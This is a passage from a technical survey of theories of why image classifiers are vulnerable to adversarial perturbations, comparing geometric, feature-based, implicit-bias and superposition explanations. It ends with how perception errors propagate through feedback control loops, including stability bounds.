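Another group of proofs holds for every possible classifier, trained or not, and relies on the shape of the space images occupy. On a sphere in many dimensions, almost all of the surface lies close to any equator. With 3,072 dimensions and a radius of 1, 95% of the surface is within 0.035 of the equator, while two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart. A classifier that cuts this sphere in half through the centre therefore leaves 95% of points within 0.035 of the opposite label. Cutting it into halves of another shape doesn't help, because no region that covers half the sphere has fewer points close to it than a hemisphere. This result is an isoperimetric inequality, and the general phenomenon is called concentration of measure. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) lists concentration of measure and the linear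 account as two common explanations, which may both be true.

The same geometry applies to a classifier's mistakes. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 1% of the sphere, and all its mistakes sit in one round cap, the arrangement that keeps them furthest from other points. A typical point is still only 0.042 from the cap. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten thousand, to one in a million, only roughly doubles that distance, to 0.086.

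In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved a relation of this kind for a simple synthetic dataset. It ties any model's error rate to the average distance to the nearest misclassified point, and the networks they trained came close to the theoretical limit. On that dataset, fragility follows from test errors alone, and a model can become much more robust only by making almost no errors. Daniely and Schacham recount that Fawzi et al. and Shafahi et al. extended the argument to other shapes, such as the cube, and to data produced by certain generative models.

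This argument is hard to apply to photographs because the proofs assume that the data spread out over a high-dimensional shape, and natural images do not seem to. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the images in one CIFAR-10 class vary in only 10 to 20 effective dimensions. On a sphere with 20 dimensions, a typical point is about 0.5 from a cap holding 1% of the surface, twelve times as far as on a sphere with 3,072. If photographs do lie on such a thin set, concentration within the set allows a classifier to be both fairly accurate and fairly robust. But concentration within the set doesn't describe the effect of perturbations that move images off it, as most of the perturbations in this report probably do.

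Human vision also poses a problem for these theorems. A theorem that covers every classifier covers people too, and people misclassify some photographs but are not fooled by changes of a few brightness steps. Daniely and Schacham point out that adversarial examples are puzzling only because humans solve the same task without them. Human resistance has limits, but estimated human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images plateaus near 90%, far above that of any network. The sensible conclusion is that at least one assumption of the theorems fails for natural images, and that fragility arises easily in high dimensions but is not inevitable.

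### The images a network is sure about

Salvatore and colleagues also attribute adversarial examples to high dimension, but they look for it in the network instead of the data. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class, such as "cat", as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. Photographs of cats make up a tiny part of this set. Early evidence suggested that networks might also confidently label many images that look nothing like their training data. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 network random noise, and it assigned one of the ten labels a probability above 50% in 93.4% of cases.

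To sample the set, Salvatore and colleagues start from an image whose 3,072 brightness values are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. They follow the gradient that raises the probability of "cat", clip any value that leaves that range, and stop once the probability passes 0.9. They repeat this from new random images to collect up to a million samples per class.

They then measure how many dimensions the samples occupy. Their main measure is the participation ratio. It starts from the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions (perpendicular axes chosen so that variation along one is uncorrelated with variation along the others) and computes

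(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Samples that vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others score exactly 10. If nearly all the variation lies in one direction, the score is close to 1.

For the standard CIFAR-10 network that scores 0% under attack, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. Another estimate, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. For an ordinary ImageNet network, the estimated dimension was more than 130,000 out of 150,528, against about 20 for photographs. For CLIP, which matches images to captions, it was more than 135,000, whether the caption was a sensible description or random letters. Since volume generally grows exponentially with dimension, the researchers describe the mismatch between networks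 and people as exponential, meaning that for every image a person would call a cat, there are astronomically many that only the network would.

Their explanation of adversarial examples follows directly. If the "cat" set extends in nearly every direction, it passes close to every image, including every photograph of a dog. They make this quantitative with a toy model in which the set is an ellipsoid of dimension d inside a space of dimension D. For a random point and a randomly placed ellipsoid, the expected squared distance between them is approximately

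(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. In the first term, every direction in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random brightness values. The second term is the shortfall when the ellipsoid is too small to reach the point in the directions it does have. In their simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

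The model predicts the trend correctly but overestimates the distance. A perturbation of 8/255 on every value has a squared length of 3.0, so even the full-dimensional ellipsoid is about four times as far away, in unsquared distance, as such an attack can reach.

The researchers then tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different degrees of robust accuracy. As robust accuracy rose, the dimension of the perceptual manifolds fell, to a participation ratio of about 250 in the most robust networks. As the dimension fell, the squared distance from random noise to the nearest confident image that the search could find rose from almost zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds to about 600 for the lowest. Distances from real photographs were slightly shorter and followed the same pattern. A smaller set of ImageNet networks showed similar trends.

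Samples from ordinary networks looked like static, but in a network with 71% robust accuracy, some samples for "horse", "dog" and "deer" were recognisable animals. These classes had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80, respectively. The result is striking because nothing in the search procedure favours images that make sense to people.

### Does lower dimension cause robustness?

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks cannot become robust until the dimension of their perceptual manifolds falls to roughly that of humans. They have good evidence that dimension correlates with robustness, but weaker evidence that high dimension causes the vulnerability, partly because of how they measured dimension.

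The search starts from uniform noise and stops as soon as it succeeds. In an ordinary network it succeeds almost at once, so the samples are practically the noise it started from. A million images of uniform noise alone would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 (slightly below 3,072 because the sample is finite), which is close to the reported figure of 3,060. In a robust network the search has to travel a long way, so the gradient changes the structure of the samples much more. Dimension and distance therefore both depend on how far the search moved, and it would be surprising if they did not correlate. A network that confidently labels almost any image of static as a cat after a slight nudge still has a real flaw. But 3,060 may not be the dimension that a search from other starting points would give, and the researchers repeated only the distance measurement with photographs as starting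 points.

A separate problem is that the 90% threshold could produce some of the correlation. Robust networks are generally less confident, so a fixed threshold selects a more extreme set of images in a robust network than in an ordinary one. Dividing all of a network's raw scores by the same number greater than 1, before they become probabilities, lowers its confidence without changing any labels. Its perceptual manifold would shrink, but its true robust accuracy would stay the same.

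The differences among the networks do not fit a simple causal explanation either. One of the 18 networks had a robust accuracy of 43%, well over half of what the best networks achieve, but its participation ratios still ranged from 1,397 for "dog" to 3,016 for "frog". Much of the improvement in robustness evidently came before the dimension had fallen very far.

*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found a correlation in the opposite direction. Networks with higher-dimensional class regions were more accurate and coped better with random noise and 15 kinds of image corruption. To measure a region's dimension, the researchers took random flat slices through image space, each passing through a training image, and searched each slice for an image that the network would assign to a chosen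 class with 50% probability. Lower-dimensional slices can hit a higher-dimensional region, so the region's dimension is roughly 3,072, the dimension of CIFAR-10 image space, minus that of the lowest-dimensional slice that reliably hits it. By this method too, well-trained CIFAR-10 networks had class regions of more than 3,000 dimensions. More training data and wider layers were also associated with higher dimension.

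The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because Fort and colleagues measured robustness to random corruption rather than to chosen perturbations, and the methods and thresholds differ. Still, the 2026 paper does not cite the earlier one, and a theory that high dimension is the root of the problem should explain why high dimension accompanied better networks in 2022. The direct test would be to train a network to have low-dimensional class regions without using any adversarial examples, then attack it. None of the 18 networks had been trained that way. Without that test, adversarial training could equally well be the common cause, pushing wrong labels away from each image and shrinking the perceptual manifold as a side effect.

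## Explanations from data and training

The shape of a network's class regions comes from the training data and the algorithm that fits the weights. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary used an input, x₂, that hardly varied and was unrelated to the label. If x₂ were instead 0.01 for every cat and −0.01 for every dog, it would help a network tell them apart, but an attacker could reverse its sign with a tiny change.

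### Predictive patterns that break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that ordinary image collections are full of such patterns. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With the label y equal to 1 or −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

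E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over images. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst perturbation for each image:

E[min over ‖η‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + η)] > 0

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. In the cat and dog example, where x₁ is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, the feature 100x₂ scores 1 without an attacker. An attacker with a budget of 0.02 can lower that score to −1, so the feature points to the wrong animal every time. The same attacker can lower the score of x₁ only from 1 to 0.98. Ordinary training rewards accuracy on unperturbed images, so it does not favor x₁ over 100x₂.

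To test this on CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set without most of the non-robust features. For each training image, they started from another image, chosen at random, and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network's last internal layer had almost the same values for both. The adjusted image shares with the training image the features that the robust network uses, while the rest comes from the unrelated picture. They trained a new network on these adjusted images in the ordinary way. As a control, they built another set using a standard network in place of the robust one.

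| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, Euclidean budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, Euclidean budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from a standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

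The last two rows used the same kind of training, so the images account for the difference between 0.82% and 48.20%. The robust images came from a network that had already gone through adversarial training, so this method doesn't avoid the need for it. But the result shows that ordinary training doesn't always produce a fragile network.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

In their other experiment, they perturbed each training image, by at most 0.5 in Euclidean distance, until a standard network gave it a chosen wrong label, and then stored the image under that label. A person looking at the new training set would see, for example, a dog labelled "cat" and conclude that the labels were wrong. A new network trained only on these images still classified many ordinary test images correctly.

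When Ilyas and colleagues chose the wrong labels at random, the new network scored 63.3% on the CIFAR-10 test set, where guessing gives 10%, and 87.9% on a nine-class version of ImageNet. When they instead labeled every class as the next one, accuracy was 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet version.

In their account, the perturbation leaves the dog's robust features in place but replaces its non-robust features with those of a cat. These faint cat patterns are then the only features consistently linked to the label "cat" in the new set. Real photographs of cats also contain them, so what the new network learns applies to those photographs too. If the perturbations had only exploited accidents in one network's weights, the new network would have learned nothing about cats.

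The fixed rule is the harder test because every dog image is now labelled as the class after dog, so a network that learned to rely on the visible dog would get the real test images wrong. The fixed rule also addresses an objection that Goh (2019) raised about the random labels in *Robust Feature Leakage*. A perturbation towards "cat" also slightly strengthens the robust features of a cat, and when the labels are otherwise random, even that small change helps predict the label. Goh trained a linear classifier on the random-label set using only provably robust features, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. The same method reached 6.81% with the fixed-rule set, which is worse than guessing.

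*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unperturbed. Wallace trained a network briefly, used it to relabel the CIFAR-10 training images, and kept only the 18,768 it mislabelled. A new network trained on these errors scored 49.7% on the test set. He concluded that the labels leak information about the network that produced them. This is true, but it explains the fixed-rule result less well, because from unperturbed images labelled by a fixed rule, a network could learn only the rule. The useful information in that experiment therefore has to come from the perturbations.

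The account also offers a reason why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since separately trained networks should learn many of the same predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the fixed-rule set, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the kinds that had learned most from this set. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applied the mislabelling procedure to medical images and found such features to be widespread.

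### Perturbations that teach nothing

Some perturbations seem to be specific to one network. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, changed the attack so that each step pushed the target network towards the wrong label while keeping ten other networks on the right one. With a budget of 8/255, the attack fooled the target 98.6% of the time, about as often as ordinary PGD. But only 0.8% of its perturbations transferred to a freshly trained network, compared with 52.1% for PGD. He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment. The network trained on his perturbations scored 2.5% on correctly labelled test images, while the one trained on PGD perturbations scored 23.7%.

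Nakkiran also constructed a task with no fragile patterns. The images are all black or all white (−1 or 1 in every pixel) with a little pixel noise, and 10% of them have the wrong label. A simple linear classifier can withstand a change of 0.9 in every pixel. He trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, and a change of 0.01 was then enough to change the network's label for nearly every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, and became fragile later by bending its boundary around the mislabelled images.

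Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted both results and said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They had claimed that fixing overfitting and similar faults would not be enough to eliminate them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and uses the name "adversarial bugs" for examples that do not use non-robust features directly. The distinction matters when an attacker has no access to a car's network and needs perturbations that transfer to it. Nakkiran's hardly ever transfer, so perturbations that exploit shared, predictive patterns are probably the greater threat in that case.

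### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

If networks get some of their accuracy from fragile patterns, removing those patterns should make them less accurate. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, 2018) constructed a task in which this loss is unavoidable. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong input x₁ equals y with probability p, say 0.95. The other d inputs are weak, each drawn from a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1 (η here is a small fixed number, not a perturbation).

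With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak input is almost useless. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each input by 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak input from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the sign of the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

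Could a cleverer rule score well on both? Consider inputs where x₁ points to 1 and the weak inputs point to −1. In ordinary data the label is usually −1, because x₁ is wrong in 5% of cases while the average is almost never wrong. Under attack, inputs that look exactly the same usually have the label 1, and they are 19 times as common. Every correct answer on the attacked inputs therefore costs errors on ordinary ones. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with ordinary error δ has a robust accuracy of at most

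δ · p / (1 − p)

which is 19δ when p is 0.95. A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs is at most 19% accurate under attack, however much data it learned from.

The proof is sound, but it depends on the classes overlapping after the attack. The weak inputs then look just as they would for the other label, and *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that such inputs are not proper adversarial examples under its definition. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) checked whether real images overlap this way. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images with different labels differ by 0.212 in at least one brightness value, almost seven times the usual budget of 0.031. Three other image datasets gave similar results after a few duplicated or very noisy images were removed.

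This separation guarantees that an accurate and robust classifier exists. If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a rule that assigns each input to the nearest class stays correct under any change smaller than r. The rule can also use class scores that change gradually. If each score is the distance to that class divided by r, it has a Lipschitz constant of 1/r.

But the rule requires knowing every possible image of every class, and a training set contains only some of them. The training image closest to a new photograph, pixel by pixel, often belongs to a different class. The separation result is compatible with the finding that people reach only about 90% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, because a distance rule can recover a picture's original label even when the picture no longer looks like that class to a person.

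So the theoretical conflict does not obviously apply to photographs, but robust networks still lose clean accuracy in practice, as Bunzel's comparison of matched networks showed in 2026. Training against larger perturbations can lower it further. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), raising the perturbation budget to 10/255 partway through a leading training method lowered clean accuracy from 82.05% to 78.82%, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 50.70% to 51.09%. Yang and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the training methods. They found that networks trained with robust methods scored much better on training images than on new ones, and that dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gap.

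The loss of ordinary accuracy from adversarial training also varies. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training images, especially of handwritten digits. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of unmodified test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, apparently because non-robust features mislead the standard networks there.

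### More data and larger networks

One reason robust networks do badly on new images may be that robustness takes more data to learn. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studied two classes of points that form overlapping round clouds. In this model, a single example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows roughly as √d, where d is the number of inputs to the classifier.

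A classifier can need more training data to resist an attack than to be accurate without one. Suppose it has 3,072 inputs, each equal to 1 for one class and −1 for the other, plus noise with standard deviation 4, and it uses the average training example as its weights. With one example, the weights are mostly noise, but their errors largely cancel in the weighted sum, and accuracy is still above 99%. An attacker who changes every input by 0.5 in the direction given by its weight makes the errors add up instead, and accuracy falls to about 2%. With ten examples, the weights are less noisy, and accuracy under the same attack is above 99%.

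Robust learning can need more data than ordinary learning even when the classes are well separated. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves this for separated classes where the amount of data needed for ordinary accuracy does not depend on the number of inputs. Unlabelled images can supply some of the extra data, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists them among the standard ways to ease the trade-off.

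Robustness may also require a larger network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a network f with p weights that fits n noisy training examples, each with d inputs, has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

c · √(nd / p)

where c depends on the amount of noise and on how closely the network fits it, and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. The inputs are on a scale where typical examples are about 1 apart, so a smooth fit would have a Lipschitz constant of around 1. That takes roughly nd weights, while about n are enough just to fit the labels. For CIFAR-10 the two numbers are 154 million and 50,000.

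The proof is a counting argument. On data that obey an isoperimetric inequality, a function with Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant, so the chance that a given function of this kind fits n random label errors is around e to the power −nd/L². A network with p weights can represent about e to the power p distinguishable functions. So p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to fit the errors, which rearranges to the formula.

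The law assumes that the data follow an isoperimetric distribution or a mixture of them, that the labels contain noise, and that the network fits the training labels more closely than the noise allows. It also assumes that the network's output varies smoothly with its weights, and that the weights are not enormous. The isoperimetric condition is doubtful for photographs, for the same reason that limited the concentration theorems. If CIFAR-10 images vary in only about 20 effective dimensions, the number of weights the law requires drops from 154 million to about one million. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with tens of millions of weights already exceed that and still have 0% accuracy under attack. Size may be necessary for robustness, but the law gives no reason to expect that ordinary training will make a large network robust.

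### When training picks the fragile solution

Many settings of the weights fit the same training data, and a training algorithm's tendency to reach one kind rather than another is called its implicit bias. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) studied two-layer ReLU networks trained on images that are almost perpendicular to one another. They proved that training with very small gradient steps produces a network that small perturbations can fool, even though a robust network fits the same images. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) extended this result to clustered data with nearly perpendicular cluster centres, where the trained network classifies new examples well but can still be fooled by small perturbations.

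In a simplified case, the data form 100 clusters, half with each of two labels, whose centres lie at distance 1 from the origin in perpendicular directions. A robust network could give each cluster its own unit, which responds only when the input lies more than halfway along that cluster's direction. An attacker would then have to move an input at a cluster centre by 0.5 to turn off the right unit. But the network could also classify every centre correctly with just one unit per label, which sums the input's components along the directions of that label's 50 clusters. A total movement of 0.1 is then enough, because the attacker can push the input slightly against all 50 directions of the right label and along all 50 of the wrong one.

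Gradient descent on the usual classification losses favours networks that separate the training examples by a given margin with small weights. Two shared units can do this with much smaller weights than 100 separate ones, so this bias favours the fragile solution. The same bias helps the network on new data, so it is hard to regard as a simple defect. The shared directions are useful non-robust features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, because they predict the label on new examples but break under small changes. The theorems do not cover deep networks or real photographs, but in Nakkiran's experiment with black and white squares, label noise made a ResNet18 fragile even though a robust solution was available.

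### Superposition

The shared units in that example are a simple case of storing many patterns in few places, which researchers who study the inner workings of networks suspect is common. They treat a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations (the numbers the layer computes) rather than as a function of the image. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 perpendicular directions. But if most features are absent from most images, the layer can store many more features in directions that overlap slightly, because overlapping features are rarely active together. This is called superposition. The overlaps cause interference, meaning that activating one feature also slightly activates others.

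A network can learn thresholds that suppress the usual interference between overlapping features, but an attacker can make that interference unusually large. Suppose a feature overlaps with 100 others by 0.1 each, and the attacker can change every feature by up to 0.05. The attacker can then move the target feature by 0.05 directly, and by a further 0.5 by changing the other 100 together.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers four lines of evidence that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples. One is a theoretical argument that superposition can account for six known facts, including transfer, the noise-like look of perturbations, the drawbacks of adversarial training, and the success of training on mislabelled adversarial images. This is weak support, since the other explanations fit many of these facts too.

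Two more lines of evidence come from toy models, which compress 100 artificial features into 20 units and then try to reconstruct them. Superposition can be measured exactly in these models, and making the features rarer increases it. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models at different levels of rarity and found that vulnerability generally rose with superposition, apart from one dip where features had settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Changing the rarity also changes the data, which complicates the comparison, but they argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it. They then tested whether making models more robust would reduce superposition. Adversarial training did both, and the ordinary models had about twice as much average interference as the robust ones. Some robust models were more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so how the features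 overlap probably matters as well as how much.

The fourth line of evidence comes from ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, and it covers only the effect of robustness on superposition. Gorton and Lewis could not test whether reducing superposition makes ResNet18 robust, because nobody has a method for changing superposition in a real network. Instead, they compared networks adversarially trained with different budgets. Superposition can't be measured directly in these networks, so they used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of features, and took lower reconstruction error as a sign of less superposition. The error was lower for more robust networks.

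They say they know of no other explanation for the lower error, but adversarial training could plausibly lower it by discarding information, because activations that contain less information are easier to rebuild even if their overlaps are unchanged. Another observation in ResNet18 fits their account better. In the last group of layers, PGD increased the average number of active features from 126 to 351, as an attack through many small overlaps should.

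Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this with non-robust features. He gave the toy model 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and adversarial training made it drop exactly the 70 weak ones at all four levels of rarity he tried. This result is less informative than it looks, because by his settings the attack budget was about 1 and no weak feature ever exceeded 0.2. An attacker therefore had several times the budget needed to erase any weak feature, so keeping those features was of little use to a model trained against that attack. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) makes the more modest claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and complements the other explanations.

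### Comparing the explanations

Most of these accounts, including the geometric ones, can be true together because they explain different things. Near-linearity explains how small changes add up to a large effect. Non-robust features and implicit bias explain why the weights correspond so poorly to what people see, and superposition describes how a layer might store the result. Limits on data and network size explain why a better solution is hard to learn. The accounts' predictions differ more clearly.

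| Explanation | Prediction that sets it apart | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Near-linearity | One gradient step should work almost as well as many | Proven for random weights; on trained networks many steps work much better |
| Concentration of measure | Any classifier that makes some errors should be fragile | Holds on synthetic data; people are an exception on photographs |
| High-dimensional class regions | Lowering the dimension by any means should give robustness | A correlation across 18 networks, with no direct test |
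| Non-robust features | Perturbations alone should teach a new network the correct labels | True for PGD, false for Nakkiran's attack |
| Too little data or too small a network | Robustness should need more of both than accuracy does | Proven in simple models; both help adversarial training |
| Implicit bias | Training should end at a fragile network even where a robust one fits | Proven for two-layer networks |
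| Superposition | Reducing overlap should reduce vulnerability | True in toy models, with no test in real networks |

The clearest conflict is between the non-robust features explanation and Tanay and Griffin's boundary tilting explanation. If perturbations only move images in directions that carry no information, as boundary tilting implies, training on mislabelled perturbed images should not help a network classify unperturbed images, but it helps considerably when the perturbations are made with PGD. Nakkiran's perturbations, however, behave as boundary tilting predicts. Both kinds of perturbation exist close to the same images, and the attack determines which kind a researcher finds.

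The rebuilt images of Ilyas and colleagues could also test the idea that high-dimensional class regions cause fragility. Training on these images makes a network partly robust without using adversarial examples. If the network's "cat" region still filled nearly all 3,072 dimensions, high dimension could not be the main cause of fragility. A low-dimensional region would support the idea better than the existing correlation does, but not conclusively, because the content of the rebuilt images comes from an adversarially trained network.

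To tell whether superposition or non-robust features better explain adversarial examples, researchers would need a way to reduce the overlap between patterns inside a real network without changing which patterns it uses. If the overlap is the main problem, the network should become much harder to fool. If the patterns themselves are fragile, storing each in its own direction would help little, because an attacker could still erase or reverse them in the image.

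## How a perception error travels round a feedback loop

A plant with a single state is enough to show most of what can happen when a perception network passes a wrong number to the controller:

x(t + 1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t)

Here x is the deviation from the target, t counts camera frames, and u is the controller's action. With no action the deviation grows by 20% per frame, so the plant is open-loop unstable. The controller pushes back in proportion to the network's estimate:

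u(t) = −k(x(t) + d(t))

where k is the controller's gain and d is the perception error. Suppose that no perturbation within the attacker's budget can push d beyond 0.1 in either direction. If x is in metres and the budget is 8/255, a Lipschitz constant of about 3.2 metres per unit of brightness would guarantee this. (The linear lane-position model used earlier to explain linearity has a constant nearly ten times as large.)

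Substituting the action into the plant's equation gives

x(t + 1) = a·x(t) − k·d(t),  with a = 1.2 − k

so a is the share of a deviation that survives from one frame to the next. A strong controller with k = 0.7 leaves half of it. A weak controller with k = 0.25 leaves 95%.

### One bad frame, or many in a row

If the network errs by 0.1 on one frame and then recovers, the strong controller moves the plant by 0.07. That deviation then halves each frame and is below 0.001 after seven frames. The weak controller reacts less, so the same error moves the plant by only 0.025, but the deviation takes about 14 frames to halve.

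If the error stays at 0.1 in the same direction, each frame adds a new shift to what is left of the old ones. The total approaches

0.1k(1 + a + a² + …) = 0.1k / (1 − a)

which is 0.14 for the strong controller and 0.5 for the weak one. At 0.14 the network reports a deviation of 0.04 and the controller pushes back by 0.028, exactly as much as the plant grows in one frame. The plant therefore stays there for as long as the error lasts.

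If the errors are random, with each frame's error equally likely to be 0.1 to the left or right, the shifts partly cancel. Their variances add, so the standard deviation of x settles at 0.1k / √(1 − a²).

| | Strong controller (k = 0.7) | Weak controller (k = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Shift from one bad frame | 0.07 | 0.025 |
| Deviation held by a persistent error | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation under random errors | 0.08 | 0.08 |

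Tests with random noise would show no difference between the two controllers, and a test with a single bad frame would favour the weak one, but under a persistent error the weak one does more than three times worse. The errors add up across frames in the same way that small perturbations add up across pixels in a linear model. *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) proves a related trade-off. Estimators tuned for the greatest accuracy under the training noise tend to do badly when the sensor's errors follow a different pattern.

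The gap between random and worst-case errors also appears with a real network in the loop. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019) trained a small network to balance a pole on a simulated cart, then added errors of up to 0.07 degrees to its reading of the pole's angle. In a million steps of random errors, the pole never strayed more than about 0.07 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.015. A 50-second sequence of errors of the same size, timed to match the loop's natural swing, drove it to 0.44 degrees. That is 29 standard deviations, so no realistic amount of random simulation would have produced it.

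### Errors that depend on the state

So far the error has been independent of x. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) points out that vision systems can have strongly biased errors that vary with the state, unlike the independent sensor noise in control textbooks. Suppose the network reads every deviation 30% too small. The controller then acts on 0.7x, so each frame now multiplies the deviation by 1.2 − 0.7k. This factor is 0.71 for the strong controller, so deviations still die out, though more slowly. For the weak controller it is 1.025, so they grow without limit.

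A bounded disturbance pushes a stable loop off target by an amount proportional to the disturbance's size, and the loop recovers when the disturbance ends. An error that grows with the state instead changes the loop's multiplier, the factor by which a deviation grows or shrinks at each step. If the multiplier exceeds 1, any deviation grows, however small. The error can be tiny at first, since a 30% underestimate of a deviation of 0.01 is an error of only 0.003.

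A short test can easily miss growth this slow. At 2.5% per frame, a deviation of 0.001 takes 187 frames to reach 0.1. Wang, Weng and Daniel report that many trained networks earned a perfect score in the cart-pole training environment but lost control when the simulation ran longer.

A firm limit on the error rules out unlimited growth in both example loops. An attacker restricted to errors of 0.1 can shrink readings by 30% only until the deviation reaches 0.33. Beyond that the error is a smaller and smaller fraction of the deviation, and the weak controller holds the plant within 0.5. But the limit has to hold wherever the plant goes. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, a 2020 paper of that title, assumes an error limit that applies only while the measured quantities stay within a given radius, and adds a constraint to the controller's design to keep them there. If the limit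 of 0.1 held only for deviations up to 0.3, the strong controller would stay inside that range. The weak one could leave it, and the figure of 0.5 would no longer be guaranteed. (How a network's own errors grow outside its training data is a subject for the next section.)

### Input-to-state stability and ultimate bounds

The example's behaviour under bounded errors fits in one inequality:

|x(t)| ≤ aᵗ|x(0)| + (k / (1 − a)) · max|d|

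One term depends on where the plant started and fades with time. The other depends on the largest error and remains. Control theorists call a system input-to-state stable if it obeys an inequality of this shape, and for nonlinear systems they write it as

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(max|d|)

where β fades to zero as time passes and γ is zero when there is no error and rises as the error does. The second term is an ultimate bound, the distance from the target within which the plant eventually stays.

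The equations for most plants can't be solved this neatly, so engineers use a Lyapunov function V, a measure of deviation that works like stored energy. They show that the change in V at each step is at most a decrease plus a term for the error. In the example, V can be |x|. In one frame it changes by at most −(1 − a)|x| + k|d|, which for the strong controller under the worst error is −0.5|x| + 0.07. This is negative whenever |x| exceeds 0.14, so beyond that distance the plant must move inward. *Identification For Control Based on Neural Networks* (2024) uses the same argument with a quadratic V to show that a many-dimensional state converges to a ball around the target. *Lyapunov Neural ODE State-Feedback Control Policies* (Ip, Makrygiorgos and Mesbah, 2024) derives a similar inequality in continuous time, with one term that decays exponentially and another that approaches a constant.

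The same idea applies when a network replaces the controller, except that its mistakes are errors in the action instead of the measurement. Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021), in *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, compared such a network with the optimal controller it imitates. If the largest difference between the two controllers' actions is small enough and the plant starts close enough to the target, the ultimate bound is proportional to that difference. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) similarly guarantees input-to-state stability when the worst imitation error is below a threshold.

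When a neural network handles perception in a feedback loop, its error is one of several inputs to the loop. *Perception-Based Sampled-Data Optimization of Dynamical Systems* (2022) bounds the system's state in terms of that error, changes in outside disturbances, and drift in the best operating point. Like ordinary stability, this bound doesn't guarantee that a car stays in its lane, because the bound can be wider than the lane.

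### The small-gain condition

Suppose the perception error d has a fixed part of at most d₀ and a part that grows with the deviation x at slope S, so that |d| ≤ d₀ + S|x|. The largest deviation that a persistent error of size 1 can cause is G = k / (1 − a), which is 1.4 for the strong controller and 5 for the weak one.

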